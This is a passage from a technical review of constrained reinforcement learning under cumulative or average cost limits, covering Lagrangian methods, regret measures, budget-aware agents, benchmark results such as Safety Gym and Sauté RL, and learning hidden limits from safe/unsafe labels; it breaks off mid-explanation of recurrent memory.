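The knapsack problem, which makes planning under an anytime limit NP-hard, is easy when the weight limit has to hold only on average. The agent takes the items with the most value per unit of weight until the next one no longer fits, then takes that one with the probability that brings the average weight up to the limit. Suppose the limit is 10, and one item has weight 6 and value 12 while another has weight 8 and value 8. The agent always takes the lighter item and takes the heavier one half the time, for an average weight of 6 + 4 = 10 and an average value of 12 + 4 = 16. Under a strict limit, the best it could do is take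 the lighter item alone, for a value of 12. The extra 4 comes from the half of runs in which it takes both items and exceeds the limit with a weight of 14.

For some resources, it is enough to limit the long-run average. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Singh, Gupta and Shroff, 2020) describes a battery-powered transmitter that has to keep its average queue of data packets short while using as little power as possible. It may do best to transmit at high power only when the queue is long or the channel is good. Only the total energy matters for the battery, so there is no reason to limit the power of each transmission separately. Long-run averages also suit tasks like this one that have no natural end, since the designer doesn't have to pick an arbitrary time at which to check the limit.

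A limit that holds only on average is much harder to defend when different runs harm different people, or when one bad run does harm that later caution can't undo.

### A price that rises and falls

The most common way to learn under an average limit is the *Lagrangian method*. It replaces the limit with a price λ per unit of cost, the *Lagrange multiplier*, and gives the agent the objective

E[R] − λ × (E[C] − d)

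where R is the total reward of a run. For any fixed λ this is an ordinary MDP. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

λ becomes the larger of 0 and λ + η × (E[C] − d)

Here η is a step size. The penalty weight goes up while the agent is over the limit and down while it is under, but never below zero.

In the two-step example with an average limit of 1, the right penalty is 10 per unit of cost. Below 10, the reward in step two outweighs the penalty and the agent always takes it, for an average cost of 1.5. Above 10, the agent never takes it, for an average cost of 0.5. At exactly 10, both choices are equally good, so taking the reward half the time is also optimal, and it meets the limit with an average cost of 1. Efroni and colleagues note that the best policy in a constrained MDP may have to randomize. It does in this example,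 because a policy that doesn't randomize can only have an average cost of 0.5 or 1.5.

The multiplier λ therefore does not settle easily. Let η = 6 and start with λ = 0. The agent takes the reward and is over the limit by ½, so λ rises by 3 each round, to 3, 6, 9 and 12. At 12 the agent stops taking the reward and is under the limit by ½, so λ falls back to 9. It then alternates between 9 and 12 forever. A smaller η would keep λ closer to 10, but the agent would still switch between always taking the reward and never taking it.

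In practice the policy usually changes gradually, which slows the swings but doesn't necessarily remove them. The penalty weight keeps rising while the agent is over the limit, so it peaks just as the agent gets back to the limit, and the agent then overcorrects. The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. *Model Compression with Exact Budget Constraints via Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) tests a Lagrangian penalty on knapsack-like problems, and in a deliberately hard case where the options are nearly tied in value, the penalty oscillates and never satisfies the constraint.

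As long as the multiplier doesn't hit zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the net amount by which the agent has exceeded the limit so far. The multiplier is thus itself a history-dependent penalty, based on a running total kept across all of training. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, add this total to the agent's state. Their penalty rate for further violations is zero while the agent is under the limit overall, then rises in proportion to the accumulated violation until it reaches a maximum. An agent that has gone over gets a bonus for bringing the total back down. Because the penalty rate is a fixed function of the state, the reward no longer changes each time the algorithm updates a multiplier, and the agent can still make up for violations later.

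### Error cancellation

If the price swings forever, whether the agent keeps to the limit during training depends on how one adds up the violations. Let Vₖ be the average cost of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. Efroni and colleagues define two measures over K episodes, which later papers call weak and strong regret:

weak regret = Σ (Vₖ − d)

strong regret = Σ max(0, Vₖ − d)

Weak regret adds up how far each episode's policy is over or under the limit, while strong regret adds up only the amounts over it. Suppose the policies alternate between 5 over the limit and 5 under it. After 1,000 episodes the weak regret is zero, while the strong regret is 500 × 5 = 2,500 and grows by 5 every second episode. Efroni and colleagues call the offsetting in weak regret *error cancellation*. With several constraints, both measures use the constraint with the largest regret. Weak and strong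 regret are also defined for reward, where each policy is compared with the best policy that keeps to the limits.

An algorithm learns to keep to the limit if its strong regret grows more slowly than K, because the average violation per episode then shrinks toward zero. Efroni and colleagues proved that methods based on linear programming achieve this, with a strong regret of order √K. For Lagrangian methods they could prove such a bound only for weak regret, and left open whether a stronger bound was possible. This matters in practice because linear programming requires a lot of computation when there are many states, so most large systems use a Lagrangian method.

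*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer. Its algorithm adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation, which discourages big swings, and its strong regret is of order √K. But the algorithm needs a starting policy that is known to stay strictly within the limit, such as driving a race car very slowly to keep it on the track, and it needs the margin by which that policy does so. Each update is also harder to compute.

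In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) remove the need for a known safe policy. They add a small bonus, scaled by τ, for choosing actions at random, and they shrink the penalty weight slightly at each update. In the two-step example, the bonus makes the agent take the reward with a probability that falls smoothly as the penalty weight rises through 10, so the penalty weight can settle.

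The multiplier λ stops changing when its decay, τλ, equals the excess over the limit, so the agent settles slightly above the limit. With τ = 0.01 and λ near 10, the agent would exceed the limit by about 0.1, taking the reward 60% of the time instead of 50%. Shrinking τ reduces this error but also weakens the damping. Müller and colleagues were able to prove a strong regret bound of order K^0.93.

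*A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent to 6/7 by adjusting the learning rate and the weight of the bonus over time. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) introduced FlexDOME, an algorithm that adds a safety margin by using a limit slightly stricter than the real one. The margin shrinks just slowly enough to cover the remaining errors, so the total violation stays nearly constant however long training lasts. In exchange, the agent loses reward, and the total loss is of order K^(5/6).

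The exponents make a big difference to how long training would have to last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds imply the following:

| Algorithm | Total violation over K episodes | Episodes needed to halve the average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | K^0.5 | 4 times as many |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | K^0.93 | about 20,000 times as many |
| Kitamura and colleagues | K^(6/7) | 128 times as many |
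| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | twice as many |

These are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithms do better in tests. In 2024, Müller and colleagues compared their algorithm with the standard Lagrangian method on random problems with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard method kept swinging and breaking the limit throughout the test, while the new algorithm's swings died down. A higher learning rate made the standard method swing faster but didn't change the size of its swings. The standard method still did better on weak regret.

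FlexDOME was the only one of three algorithms to keep violations near zero in tests where it also had to estimate the limit from noisy observations. With a fixed limit, it was still the safest but earned slightly less reward than the algorithm of Kitamura and colleagues. However, Zuo and colleagues scaled the proof's margin down by a factor of 100,000 because it was far too cautious. Müller and colleagues also chose their settings by hand. The experiments are therefore good evidence that damping works on small problems, but weaker evidence about the exact settings in the theorems.

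Even a strong regret of zero doesn't mean that every run keeps to the limit. Strong regret doesn't let a cautious policy offset a reckless one, but Vₖ is an average over the runs that a policy could produce, so a policy's low-cost runs can still offset its high-cost ones. The agent that has a cost of 100 in one run out of ten and 0 in the rest has no strong regret under a limit of 10, yet it would go far over the limit in about 100 of 1,000 episodes.

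### Pooling across budgets

Agents can also offset a violation on one task, or with one user, by staying under the limit on another. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, train language-model agents that receive a new budget for each task, such as a maximum number of steps. They point out that if one constraint covers all the budgets, an agent can exceed tight budgets and compensate by staying well under generous ones.

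For example, suppose half the tasks have a budget of 10 and half have a budget of 30. An agent that spends 15 on each task in the first group and 25 on each in the second is on budget on average, but it overspends on every task with the smaller budget. Limiting how often the agent overspends doesn't solve this. If there are ten equally common budgets and the agent may overspend on 10% of tasks, it could overspend on every task with the smallest budget and stay within the limit, as long as it never overspends on the others.

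An agent that offsets high costs with lower costs elsewhere is following its specification. The specification permits these offsets, and the agent earns more reward by using them. It isn't manipulating the cost record, because the recorded costs are correct and its costs really were lower elsewhere. A designer who objects to the result has to change the limit.

Lamb and colleagues do so by giving each budget b its own constraint:

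P(C > b, given that the budget is b) ≤ δ for every b

Each budget then has its own penalty weight, which rises when the agent exceeds that budget in more than a fraction δ of runs and falls when it does so in fewer. Staying within a budget of 30 no longer lowers the penalty for exceeding a budget of 10. The agent can still overspend on hard tasks and make up for it on easy ones with the same budget, because each constraint averages over tasks. Preventing this would require separate constraints for hard and easy tasks, which would leave fewer runs for estimating each rate of overspending.

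Lamb and colleagues also cap the penalty weights, so that solving a task over budget never scores worse than failing within it. Once a weight reaches its cap, the rate of budget overruns can stay above δ. They conclude that a strict budget still requires a cutoff while the agent is in use.

*Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) combines penalties with a cutoff in a mobile network where each base station has an energy budget and each user may switch stations only a limited number of times. During training, each budget has its own penalty, and the agents may exceed the budgets so they can learn from the violations. Once deployed, the system switches off any station without enough energy for another step, and a user with no switches left can request only the last station that served them. The cutoff guarantees that every run stays within the budgets, even if the policy has learned to do so only on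 average. But it can't make the agents use their budgets well, and a station that uses up its energy early will be off when users need it later.

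## Do reinforcement-learning agents learn cumulative limits?

In simulations, agents can learn to stay within a cumulative limit, and seeing how much of it is left helps them. An agent that keeps to its limit after training may still have broken it many times while learning, or may break it again when conditions change. Most experiments measure only behavior after training.

### Safety Gym

In 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for agents that must respect limits. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023) describes these tasks, in which a simple "point" robot, a car or a four-legged robot has to reach a goal, press a button or push an object while avoiding hazards. Mistakes add to a total for the episode, and researchers usually limit the average total to 25. They often compare Lagrangian agents with agents trained by *constrained policy optimization*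 (CPO), which builds the limit into each policy update.

Such methods greatly reduce costs but often still exceed the limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later collection of similar tasks, reports costs as multiples of the limit. When the point robot had to press buttons, an agent trained without a limit had a cost of 6.06 times the limit. Seven of the eight other algorithms still exceeded it, by 13% to 119%, and the one that complied earned no reward. With a four-legged robot, six of the eight kept to the limit, but none of those six earned more than 2% of the unconstrained agent's reward. The eight algorithms did much better on a running task with a speed limit, where they cut the cost from 36.77 times the cost limit to at most 1.01 times.

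A limit of zero is even harder to meet. *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, found that CPO and Lagrangian methods struggle to eliminate violations even with a limit of zero. In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Lagrangian agents with a limit of zero became unstable in training and never earned a reasonable reward. One reason may be that the multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, falls only when the average cost is below the limit. If costs are never negative, the average can't be below zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall.

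### Single runs after training

Average costs don't show how many runs went over the limit. Sootla and colleagues therefore looked at individual runs when they tested Sauté RL, which shows the agent its remaining budget and penalizes it for going over. They trained each method with five random seeds and tested each resulting policy on 100 runs (25 for one planning method).

In the simplest task that Sootla and colleagues tested, an agent swings a pendulum upright with a penalty budget of 30. Each step adds a penalty of up to 1, depending on the angle, and the penalty is highest at 25 degrees to one side of upright. Holding the pole upright still adds 0.5 per step, so the agent uses up its budget even when it does the task correctly. The researchers added their method to three standard learning algorithms, TRPO, PPO and SAC. With the method added, none of the three broke the limit in 500 test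 runs each, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions all had runs that did. This is strong evidence that violations are rare, but it can't establish that they have probability zero. A policy that broke the limit in 0.6% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of 500 clean ones.

In the double-pendulum task, the agent balances two linked poles for up to 200 steps, with a limit of 40 on its total cost. Keeping the lower pole upright throughout would bring the total to 100, so to last all 200 steps within the limit, the agent has to keep that pole leaning toward the safe side by about 15 degrees on average. CPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO met the limit on average, but their costs varied widely between runs. They pursued reward from some starting positions and kept costs low from others, and in some runs they behaved much like an agent with no limit. The system is deterministic, so chance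 events during a run can't explain the variation. The Sauté version of TRPO had the best overall results.

Two further tasks involved a robot arm with a budget of 10 and wheeled robots from Safety Gym with a budget of 20. The table gives the costs for the arm and the point robot, which Sootla and colleagues measured on training runs instead of separate test runs:

| Agent | Arm: average | Arm: 99th percentile | Point robot: average | Point robot: 99th percentile |
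|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 18.15 | 19.36 | 16.18 | 55.08 |
| CPO | 9.95 | 13.18 | 17.92 | 58.04 |
| Lagrangian TRPO | 6.44 | 14.85 | 19.21 | 55.05 |
| Tail-risk limit (CVaR) | 7.81 | 17.41 | 0.93 | 33.02 |
| Sauté TRPO | 4.51 | 9.12 | 0.19 | 0.00 |

CPO kept the arm's average cost at 9.95, almost exactly the limit set for the average, but at least one run in ten had a cost of 11.69 or more. Sauté TRPO kept the cost under 10 in at least 99% of runs and earned nearly as much reward. The tail-risk agent was supposed to control the worst 1% of runs but failed to do so on either task.

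The Safety Gym comparison is less informative than it looks. Sootla and colleagues set the budget close to the average cost of the agent with no limit. That agent therefore already met the limit on average, and CPO and the Lagrangian agent had little reason to behave differently. All three had a cost of 52 or more in at least a tenth of their runs. The paper also tuned the settings of Sauté TRPO for these tasks but used the defaults for the other methods. Since Sauté TRPO had a cost of zero in at least 99% of runs, it had learned to avoid the hazard rather than to ration a budget of 20. In separate tests, a few runs still broke the limit, and in a few others the agent stayed safe but did badly at the task.

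### What happens without the account

Sootla and colleagues also tested their method with parts removed. When they hid the remaining budget from the double-pendulum agent but kept the penalty, the agent became too cautious, left much of its budget unused and earned far less reward, much as in the two-step example. When they removed the penalty but left the budget visible, the agent behaved as if it had no limit.

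Hiding the remaining budget from the agent made little difference on the single-pendulum task. Every test run started from nearly the same position, so the remaining budget was similar at the same point in every run and the agent didn't need to see it. Testing only this task could have given the false impression that agents don't need to see their remaining budget.

The size of the penalty, n, mattered less than one might expect. The theory calls for n to go to infinity, but a moderate value worked better in training. On the double pendulum, average reward rose from 75 with n = 0 to 84 with n = 1,000, then fell to 76 with n = 100,000. At least 95% of runs stayed within the budget in every case. Even n = 0 discourages violations, because the agent stops earning reward once it exceeds the budget. Very large penalties produced more outliers, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical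 problems, since the ordinary reward for a step is at most about 1.

### Penalties for a whole run

Sauté RL applies the same penalty at each step after the budget runs out, however large the overrun. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) bases the penalty on the run's total cost, D, and lets the agent see its cost so far. If D exceeds the limit d, the run loses λ × D; otherwise there is no penalty. If the designer subtracts λ × (D − d) instead, the penalty controls the average size of overruns.

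Let R₁ be the best average reward without a limit and R₂ the best with a limit that holds in every run. Jiang and colleagues prove that the agent will go over in at most a fraction α of runs if

λ ≥ (R₁ − R₂) / (α × d)

The agent can always switch to the safe policy and earn R₂, so it will never choose a policy whose average penalty exceeds R₁ − R₂. Each violation adds a penalty of more than λ × d, so violations must be rare.

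In the two-step example, R₁ is 10, R₂ is 5 and d is 1, so the formula gives λ = 50 for limiting violations to 10% of runs. But any λ above 5 eliminates violations, because a run that breaks the limit has a total cost of 2 and earns a total reward of only 10. The formula can therefore give a penalty many times larger than necessary.

Jiang and colleagues tested the method on an 8 × 8 grid where the agent earns 100 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step. Crossing a pit adds a random cost between 1 and 1.5. The total cost may average at most 2, so crossing one pit stays within the limit but crossing two exceeds it. Their two agents met the limit after about 1,000 episodes. A rival method based on Lyapunov functions, which turn the overall limit into a limit on each decision, earned more reward but incurred more than twice the permitted cost. Penalty weights of 1, 5 and 10 all worked, while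 a weight of 0.001 had about as little effect as no penalty. These results are averages over five training runs, so they don't show how often single episodes exceeded the limit. Jiang and colleagues note that designers may have to tune the penalty for each new task.

### Violations during training

An agent that learns by trial and error usually has to break a limit before it can learn what breaks it. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, try to reduce these violations with a method called Simmer, which starts training with a budget below the real one and raises it in stages. They had noticed that agents with low budgets have smaller bursts of cost early in training. One version of Simmer adjusts the budget with a feedback controller, which responds to current and past errors. Another version learns by trial and error when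 to raise or lower the budget.

On the pendulum, both versions broke the limit in fewer training runs than Sauté RL with a fixed budget. The feedback controller did better but needed a planned schedule. Neither version could prevent an initial burst of violations, and Sootla and colleagues see no way to do so without further assumptions about the environment.

Simmer was also tested on six Safety Gym tasks with an average limit of 25, with the budget raised from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Its cost per step over all of training was 22% to 30% lower than that of a strong Lagrangian method. Most of this reduction probably comes from the schedule itself. The average of 10, 15, 20 and 25 is 17.5, which is 30% below 25, so an agent that simply used up its budget at every stage would show about the same reduction. By the end of training, Simmer's average cost was slightly over 25 on three of the six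 tasks, and the Lagrangian method's was over on one. Simmer also earned less reward on some tasks. With the car, it earned 24 instead of 27 when the task was to reach a goal, but slightly more when the task was to press buttons or push an object.

Showing the agent its remaining budget also helped when the limit had to hold only on average. In theory, such an agent can do equally well without this information, but it may learn faster with it. On the pendulum, a Lagrangian version of PPO had trouble converging on a policy. With the remaining budget in its state, it kept its average cost within the limit almost throughout training. Sootla and colleagues suggest that the budget shows the agent at every step how close it is to a violation, while an agent without it gets that information only after the episode.

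The limit can instead start loose and tighten during training. *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) uses this schedule to let the agent explore early on. The agent gradually comes to meet the final limit and earns more reward than agents trained with rival methods. This is a reasonable choice in a simulator, where exceeding the limit hurts nobody, but a poor one for a robot that learns on real equipment.

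*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) comes closer to preventing violations during training. Its method, CERL, learns a model of its surroundings and estimates how uncertain that model is. It also uses a log barrier, a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches the limit from below. On three tasks with the point robot and a budget of 25 per episode, CERL was the only one of the three methods compared to stay safe throughout learning. The other two were CPO and LAMBDA, a Lagrangian method that also learns a model. CERL gave up some reward on at least one task to stay safe.

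An agent whose task never ends cannot start afresh, and its violations during learning count like any others. For such tasks, Yu and colleagues proved that with their penalty on the accumulated violation, both the lost reward and the net violation over T steps are of order √T. The average violation per step therefore halves when the agent runs four times as long. In a test of 32,000 steps, repeated ten times, both totals grew more slowly than the number of steps, while two of the rival algorithms accumulated violations at a steady rate. But the method needs a lot of memory, because the algorithm plans for every possible value of the running total in every state. In the proof, that total can take up to 4T^1.5 + 1 values, or about 23 million for 32,000 steps.

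### Learning from records

An agent can avoid trial and error by learning from records of what others did. Brahmanage and Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Hard Constraints*, use such records to estimate Q(s, a), the lowest average cost the agent could incur from then on if it takes action a in state s. An agent with a remaining budget b may take only actions with Q(s, a) ≤ b, and among these it seeks the most reward. Because Q doesn't depend on the reward, the method can learn it separately and needs no penalty weight that swings up and down.

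When outcomes are random, subtracting each cost from the budget doesn't work, because bad luck can leave the agent with less than it needs even if it is careful from then on. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore update the budget differently. Let V(s′) be the lowest average future cost from the next state s′. Then

b′ = V(s′) + (b − Q(s, a)) / γ

The agent's new budget is what it now needs plus what it had to spare before. Suppose that γ = 1, the budget is 5, and an action that uses none of the budget leads with equal probability to a state that needs at least 2 or one that needs at least 6. Then Q is 4 and the agent has 1 to spare, so its new budget is either 3 or 7. The average is still 5, but a run that reaches the second state may use 7, so the limit holds only on average. The minimal budget of Castellano and colleagues, which allows for the worst outcome, would rule this action out because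 the second state needs at least 6 and the budget is only 5.

On each of 38 standard tasks, the method's average cost was within the limit, and on 16 it beat all the rival methods. Each result averages over three cost limits, three random seeds and 20 test episodes, so the average can hide runs that exceeded a small limit if others stayed well under a large one. The spread of the results suggests that this sometimes happened. When the point robot had to press buttons, the average cost was 0.79 times the limit with a standard deviation of 2.10, which is possible only if some of the costs were well over the limit.

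Brahmanage and Kumar also trained an agent on about two years of ship movements in the Singapore Strait. The agent steers one ship to its destination and incurs a cost of 1 when it comes within 555 meters of another. It came that close in 26% of test episodes and reached its destination in 88%. The human captains came that close in 30%. Three rival agents did so less often, in 23%, 17% and 11% of episodes, but reached their destinations in only 73%, 23% and 0%, respectively. The agent's improvement on the captains is small, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over three seeds. The other ships replayed their recorded routes, so they could not react to the agent.

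Even this test, which uses real traffic data, tracks a much simpler running total than a patient's lifetime dose of doxorubicin or the wear on a battery. The simulator detects every close encounter exactly, and the count restarts with each voyage. Drug doses and battery wear carry over from one use to the next, and people can only estimate the resulting harm. An agent that rations a simulated budget well could still do badly under those conditions.

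### Changed conditions

A new budget is the easiest change to handle, since it only changes the starting value of a number the agent already sees. Sootla and colleagues trained Sauté agents with a budget of 60 and tested them with budgets of 40 and 80. The agents did about as well as those trained for these budgets, although a few runs exceeded the limit. Agents trained on random budgets between 5 and 100 kept to the new limits more consistently.

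It's harder to cope with changes in the surroundings, because the agent may misjudge what its actions will cost. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, leaves the trained policy alone and checks each action before the agent takes it. With a remaining budget b and k steps to go, the highest permitted cost for the next action is

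(b / k) × g

where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action would cost more, the system replaces it with the one that has the lowest predicted risk.

This rule keeps every run within the budget if the system predicts costs correctly and an action costing at most b / k is always available. Such an action leaves at least b / k for each remaining step, so the total can't exceed the budget. The two-step example has no such action in step one, because the limit there is 0.5 and a cost of 1 may occur by chance whatever the agent does.

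The rule also spreads the budget evenly, whatever opportunities lie ahead. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, an agent that has used none of it still can't take an action that uses 1 unit until the last ten steps. If the best use of the budget is such an action at step 20, the agent has to pass it up. An agent that had learned the shadow price of its budget would take it.

Tomashevskiy tested the system in four driving simulations, each with four levels of change in the traffic. The average collision rate across all of them fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. This shows that checking actions can make an ordinary policy much safer, but not that the budget was responsible, because the only comparison was with the same policy without any checks. A fixed threshold might have worked equally well. At least one set of reported figures is also probably a copying error. For the unchecked policy in the merging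 task, the collision rates at two traffic levels are 0.1231 and 0.1992, and the minimum distances to other cars are 12.31 and 19.92, with identical standard deviations.

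## Can an agent learn a limit whose running total it cannot see?

In the experiments so far, someone could measure the cost of every step, but often people can only judge a whole run. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) describes a car that leaves its lane to avoid a pothole. Its time outside the lane is easy to measure, but how much is acceptable depends on speed, road and weather, so any fixed cost and limit will sometimes be wrong. A passenger could still say afterwards whether the drive was acceptable.

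When the running total is hidden, the learner has only records of states and actions, each labeled "safe" or "unsafe". It has to work out from many such records what uses up the allowance, and the agent needs a memory that stands in for the missing total. In simulations this works fairly well as long as conditions stay the same. But very different ways of calculating the total can fit the same labels, and they may give different results once the agent does something new.

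### Which action used up the allowance?

Suppose a robot may spend at most three steps of each run in a hot room, and somebody labels a run of 1,000 steps "unsafe" because the robot spent four steps there. A learner can't tell from the label which steps mattered. Working that out is the *credit assignment problem*. Even a learner that knew the room was the cause could divide the blame in two ways. It could give each of the four steps a quarter, because each added one to the total, or it could put all the blame on the fourth, because the first three alone were within the limit.

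The simplest approach is to copy the label on a segment of a run to every step in it. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) does this with a method called RLSF, which assumes that the designer knows the limit but not the costs. An evaluator labels a segment unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe step. RLSF gives a state-action pair a cost of 1 if it occurs more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones, and 0 otherwise.

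With enough feedback, this method assigns a cost to every unsafe step, but it can also assign costs to safe ones. If every run starts in the same safe hallway and 60% of runs later end in a collision, the hallway gets a cost of 1. These errors make the agent too cautious, and they are guaranteed to disappear only if each segment is a single step.

On 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF earned about 80% or more of the reward that a Lagrangian agent that knew the true cost earned in its best run. However, in all four tasks with a budget above zero, Chirra and colleagues used segments of one step. Those results show that an agent can learn which steps carry a cost when each step is labelled, which is much easier than learning it from labels for whole runs.

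### A memory trained on labels

Low and Kumar train a network to do the remembering. They first let an ordinary agent learn the task without a limit and keep about 400,000 of its runs. A script labels these runs, and shorter pieces of them, as safe or unsafe. A *recurrent network* then reads each run one step at a time and carries forward a short list of numbers, h, that summarizes what it has read:

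hₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ)

At each step the network also estimates the probability pₜ that the step is safe, given h. The product of these probabilities is the estimated probability that the whole run is safe, and training adjusts the network to make the products match the labels. The agent sees h along with the state, so h replaces the running total.

The agent's goal is to earn as much reward as possible while at least 90% of its runs are safe. To apply standard methods, Low and Kumar turn the product into a sum by taking logarithms. Each step gets a cost of −log pₜ, and the average total per run may be at most −log 0.9, or about 0.105. This is stricter than the original goal. If the network gives safe runs a probability of 1 and unsafe runs a probability of 0.001, each unsafe run has a total cost of 6.9, so only about 1.5% of runs can be unsafe.

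Most of Low and Kumar's nine tasks limit recent behavior instead of a lifetime total. A two-legged walker must keep its average speed over the last 50 steps below a threshold, and a ball or car may spend at most 15% of the last 20 steps outside a safe zone. The network classified 97% to 99% of runs correctly, and the agent learned to keep to the limits. Hiding h from the agent made it less safe or less successful on three tasks, but it still did reasonably well on most tasks. Low and Kumar suggest that the current state often contains enough information about the past. They didn't compare the agent with one that knew the true limit, so their results don't show how much reward it lost by having to learn the limit.

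Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, had already trained recurrent networks on a numerical score for each run. In one task, a spacecraft must spend 50 steps on a landing pad before taking off again, and the state doesn't include how many it has spent there. Agents that used the network's memory did as well as agents that could see the hidden information, and sometimes better. But a score carries much more information than a safe or unsafe label, and Early and colleagues knew beforehand that a memory of two numbers would be enough.

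### TraCeS

The TraCeS method of Low and colleagues needs neither the cost nor the limit. Its network estimates Pₜ, the probability that the run is still within the limit after step t. A violation can't be undone, so Pₜ never rises, and the learned cost of a step is

−log(Pₜ / Pₜ₋₁)

If P falls from 0.9 to 0.3, the step costs about 1.1. If P falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the step costs about 0.01.

These learned costs differ from the true ones. With a perfect network, P would be 1 until the run broke the limit and 0 afterwards, so the step that broke the limit would carry the entire cost. In the experiments, the learned cost usually peaked near that step. This pattern resembles the bridge toll with ten free crossings, where the early crossings cost nothing but bring the driver closer to paying. An agent that sees h can still learn to ration its budget, because it can predict the later cost.

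Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden limit of 25, where each step had a true cost of 0 or 1. The table compares TraCeS with three other methods on five of these tasks. CPPO-PID, a Lagrangian method that sets the penalty weight with a feedback controller, receives the true cost and the limit. RLSF receives only the limit. C-T receives neither and fits a cost function and a limit directly to the labels, without a memory. Each entry gives the average reward, then the average cost.

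| Task | CPPO-PID | RLSF | C-T | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle2 | 14.9 / 22.6 | 13.7 / 20.2 | 15.3 / 44.0 | 15.2 / 11.9 |
| Ant | 3,285 / 12.8 | 2,221 / 5.8 | 3,097 / 20.3 | 2,885 / 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 / 3.6 | 2,469 / 0.5 | 2,624 / 99.7 | 2,373 / 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,357 / 12.7 | 1,578 / 20.4 | 1,620 / 284.2 | 1,611 / 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,563 / 14.0 | 2,798 / 0.3 | 2,491 / 16.7 | 2,211 / 24.1 |

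TraCeS kept its average cost under 25 on all 12 tasks, and C-T did so on five. Compared with CPPO-PID, TraCeS earned between 21% less reward and 19% more. The worst shortfall was on HalfCheetah, where TraCeS also had six times CPPO-PID's cost, so extra caution doesn't explain it. A standard Lagrangian agent went over 25 on five tasks even though it was given the true cost. The goal set for TraCeS was to keep 90% of runs within the limit, and these averages don't show whether it did.

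The labels were also more frequent than "safe or unsafe" suggests. On the longer tasks, the network received a label every 20 steps, so a 1,000-step run had 50 labels. A person could supply all 50 by marking roughly when the run broke the limit. When each run had only one label, at its end, and 5,000 runs were labeled, the average cost was 50.8 on HalfCheetah and 26.6 on another of the four tasks tested.

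Wrong labels hurt performance much more on some tasks than on others. In tests with 1,000 labeled runs, mislabeling 5% of segments raised Hopper's average cost from 18 to 34, while three other tasks stayed under 25. In the only test with human labels, a person watched HalfCheetah and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. TraCeS kept it upright in 20 of 30 test runs, and RLSF in 15 of 30. Because a fall is a single event, this test provides little evidence about learning running totals.

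### Recovering the account as a finite machine

A recurrent network's memory is hard to interpret. Gaon and Brafman instead use the agent's runs to learn a finite machine, much like a reward machine, that determines when the agent earns a reward. The same approach could learn when a run breaks a limit. For the hot room, the smallest correct machine has five states: zero, one, two or three steps in the room, and "limit broken". Once learned, this machine counts correctly on runs of any length, and a designer can check it by eye.

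One of Gaon and Brafman's two methods uses an algorithm called L\*. The learner tries out sequences of actions, groups histories that have given the same results under every continuation tried so far, and builds a finite machine from the groups. It revises the machine whenever a run contradicts it. Gaon and Brafman prove that if a finite machine can describe the reward and the agent keeps trying every action, the agent eventually learns an optimal policy, provided the underlying learning algorithm would learn one in an ordinary MDP.

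The proof relies on the agent eventually reproducing any sequence the algorithm queries. L\* did well in a test where the agent only chose among levers, which made sequences easy to reproduce. Reproducing them was hard in a 5 × 5 grid where the robot's moves often failed and the objects started in random places. When the reward for picking fruit depended on cleaning up all the stains first, L\* made little progress in 25 million steps. The implementation stopped trying a sequence after a fixed number of attempts and recorded it as unrewarded, which could be wrong.

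Their other method, EDSM, builds a machine from recorded runs by merging states that seem equivalent. It did better on that task but took about 8 million steps to find a good policy, compared with 2 million for an agent given the correct machine at the start. An early wrong merge can ruin the result, and finding the exact machine from an arbitrary set of examples is computationally hard.

Long memories are a bigger obstacle. If the robot may spend at most three of any 20 consecutive steps in the hot room, the smallest machine that tracks this limit has 1,141 states. Gaon and Brafman treated any machine with more than 20 states as a failure and tried again with shorter runs. A finite machine can't track totals of arbitrary fractions unless the learner rounds them.

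Noise is also a problem, because a single wrong label can make the learner add states that don't correspond to anything real. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes several earlier methods for learning reward machines as fragile when rewards are noisy. *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025) uses machines with probabilistic internal states, a compromise between a strict machine and a recurrent network.

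A recurrent network can store fractions, and nobody has to choose its number of states. But its memory can fade. Low and Kumar's network and TraCeS both use a common design, the gated recurrent unit, which updates each number in its memory as follows:

new value = (1 − z) × old value + z × candidate value

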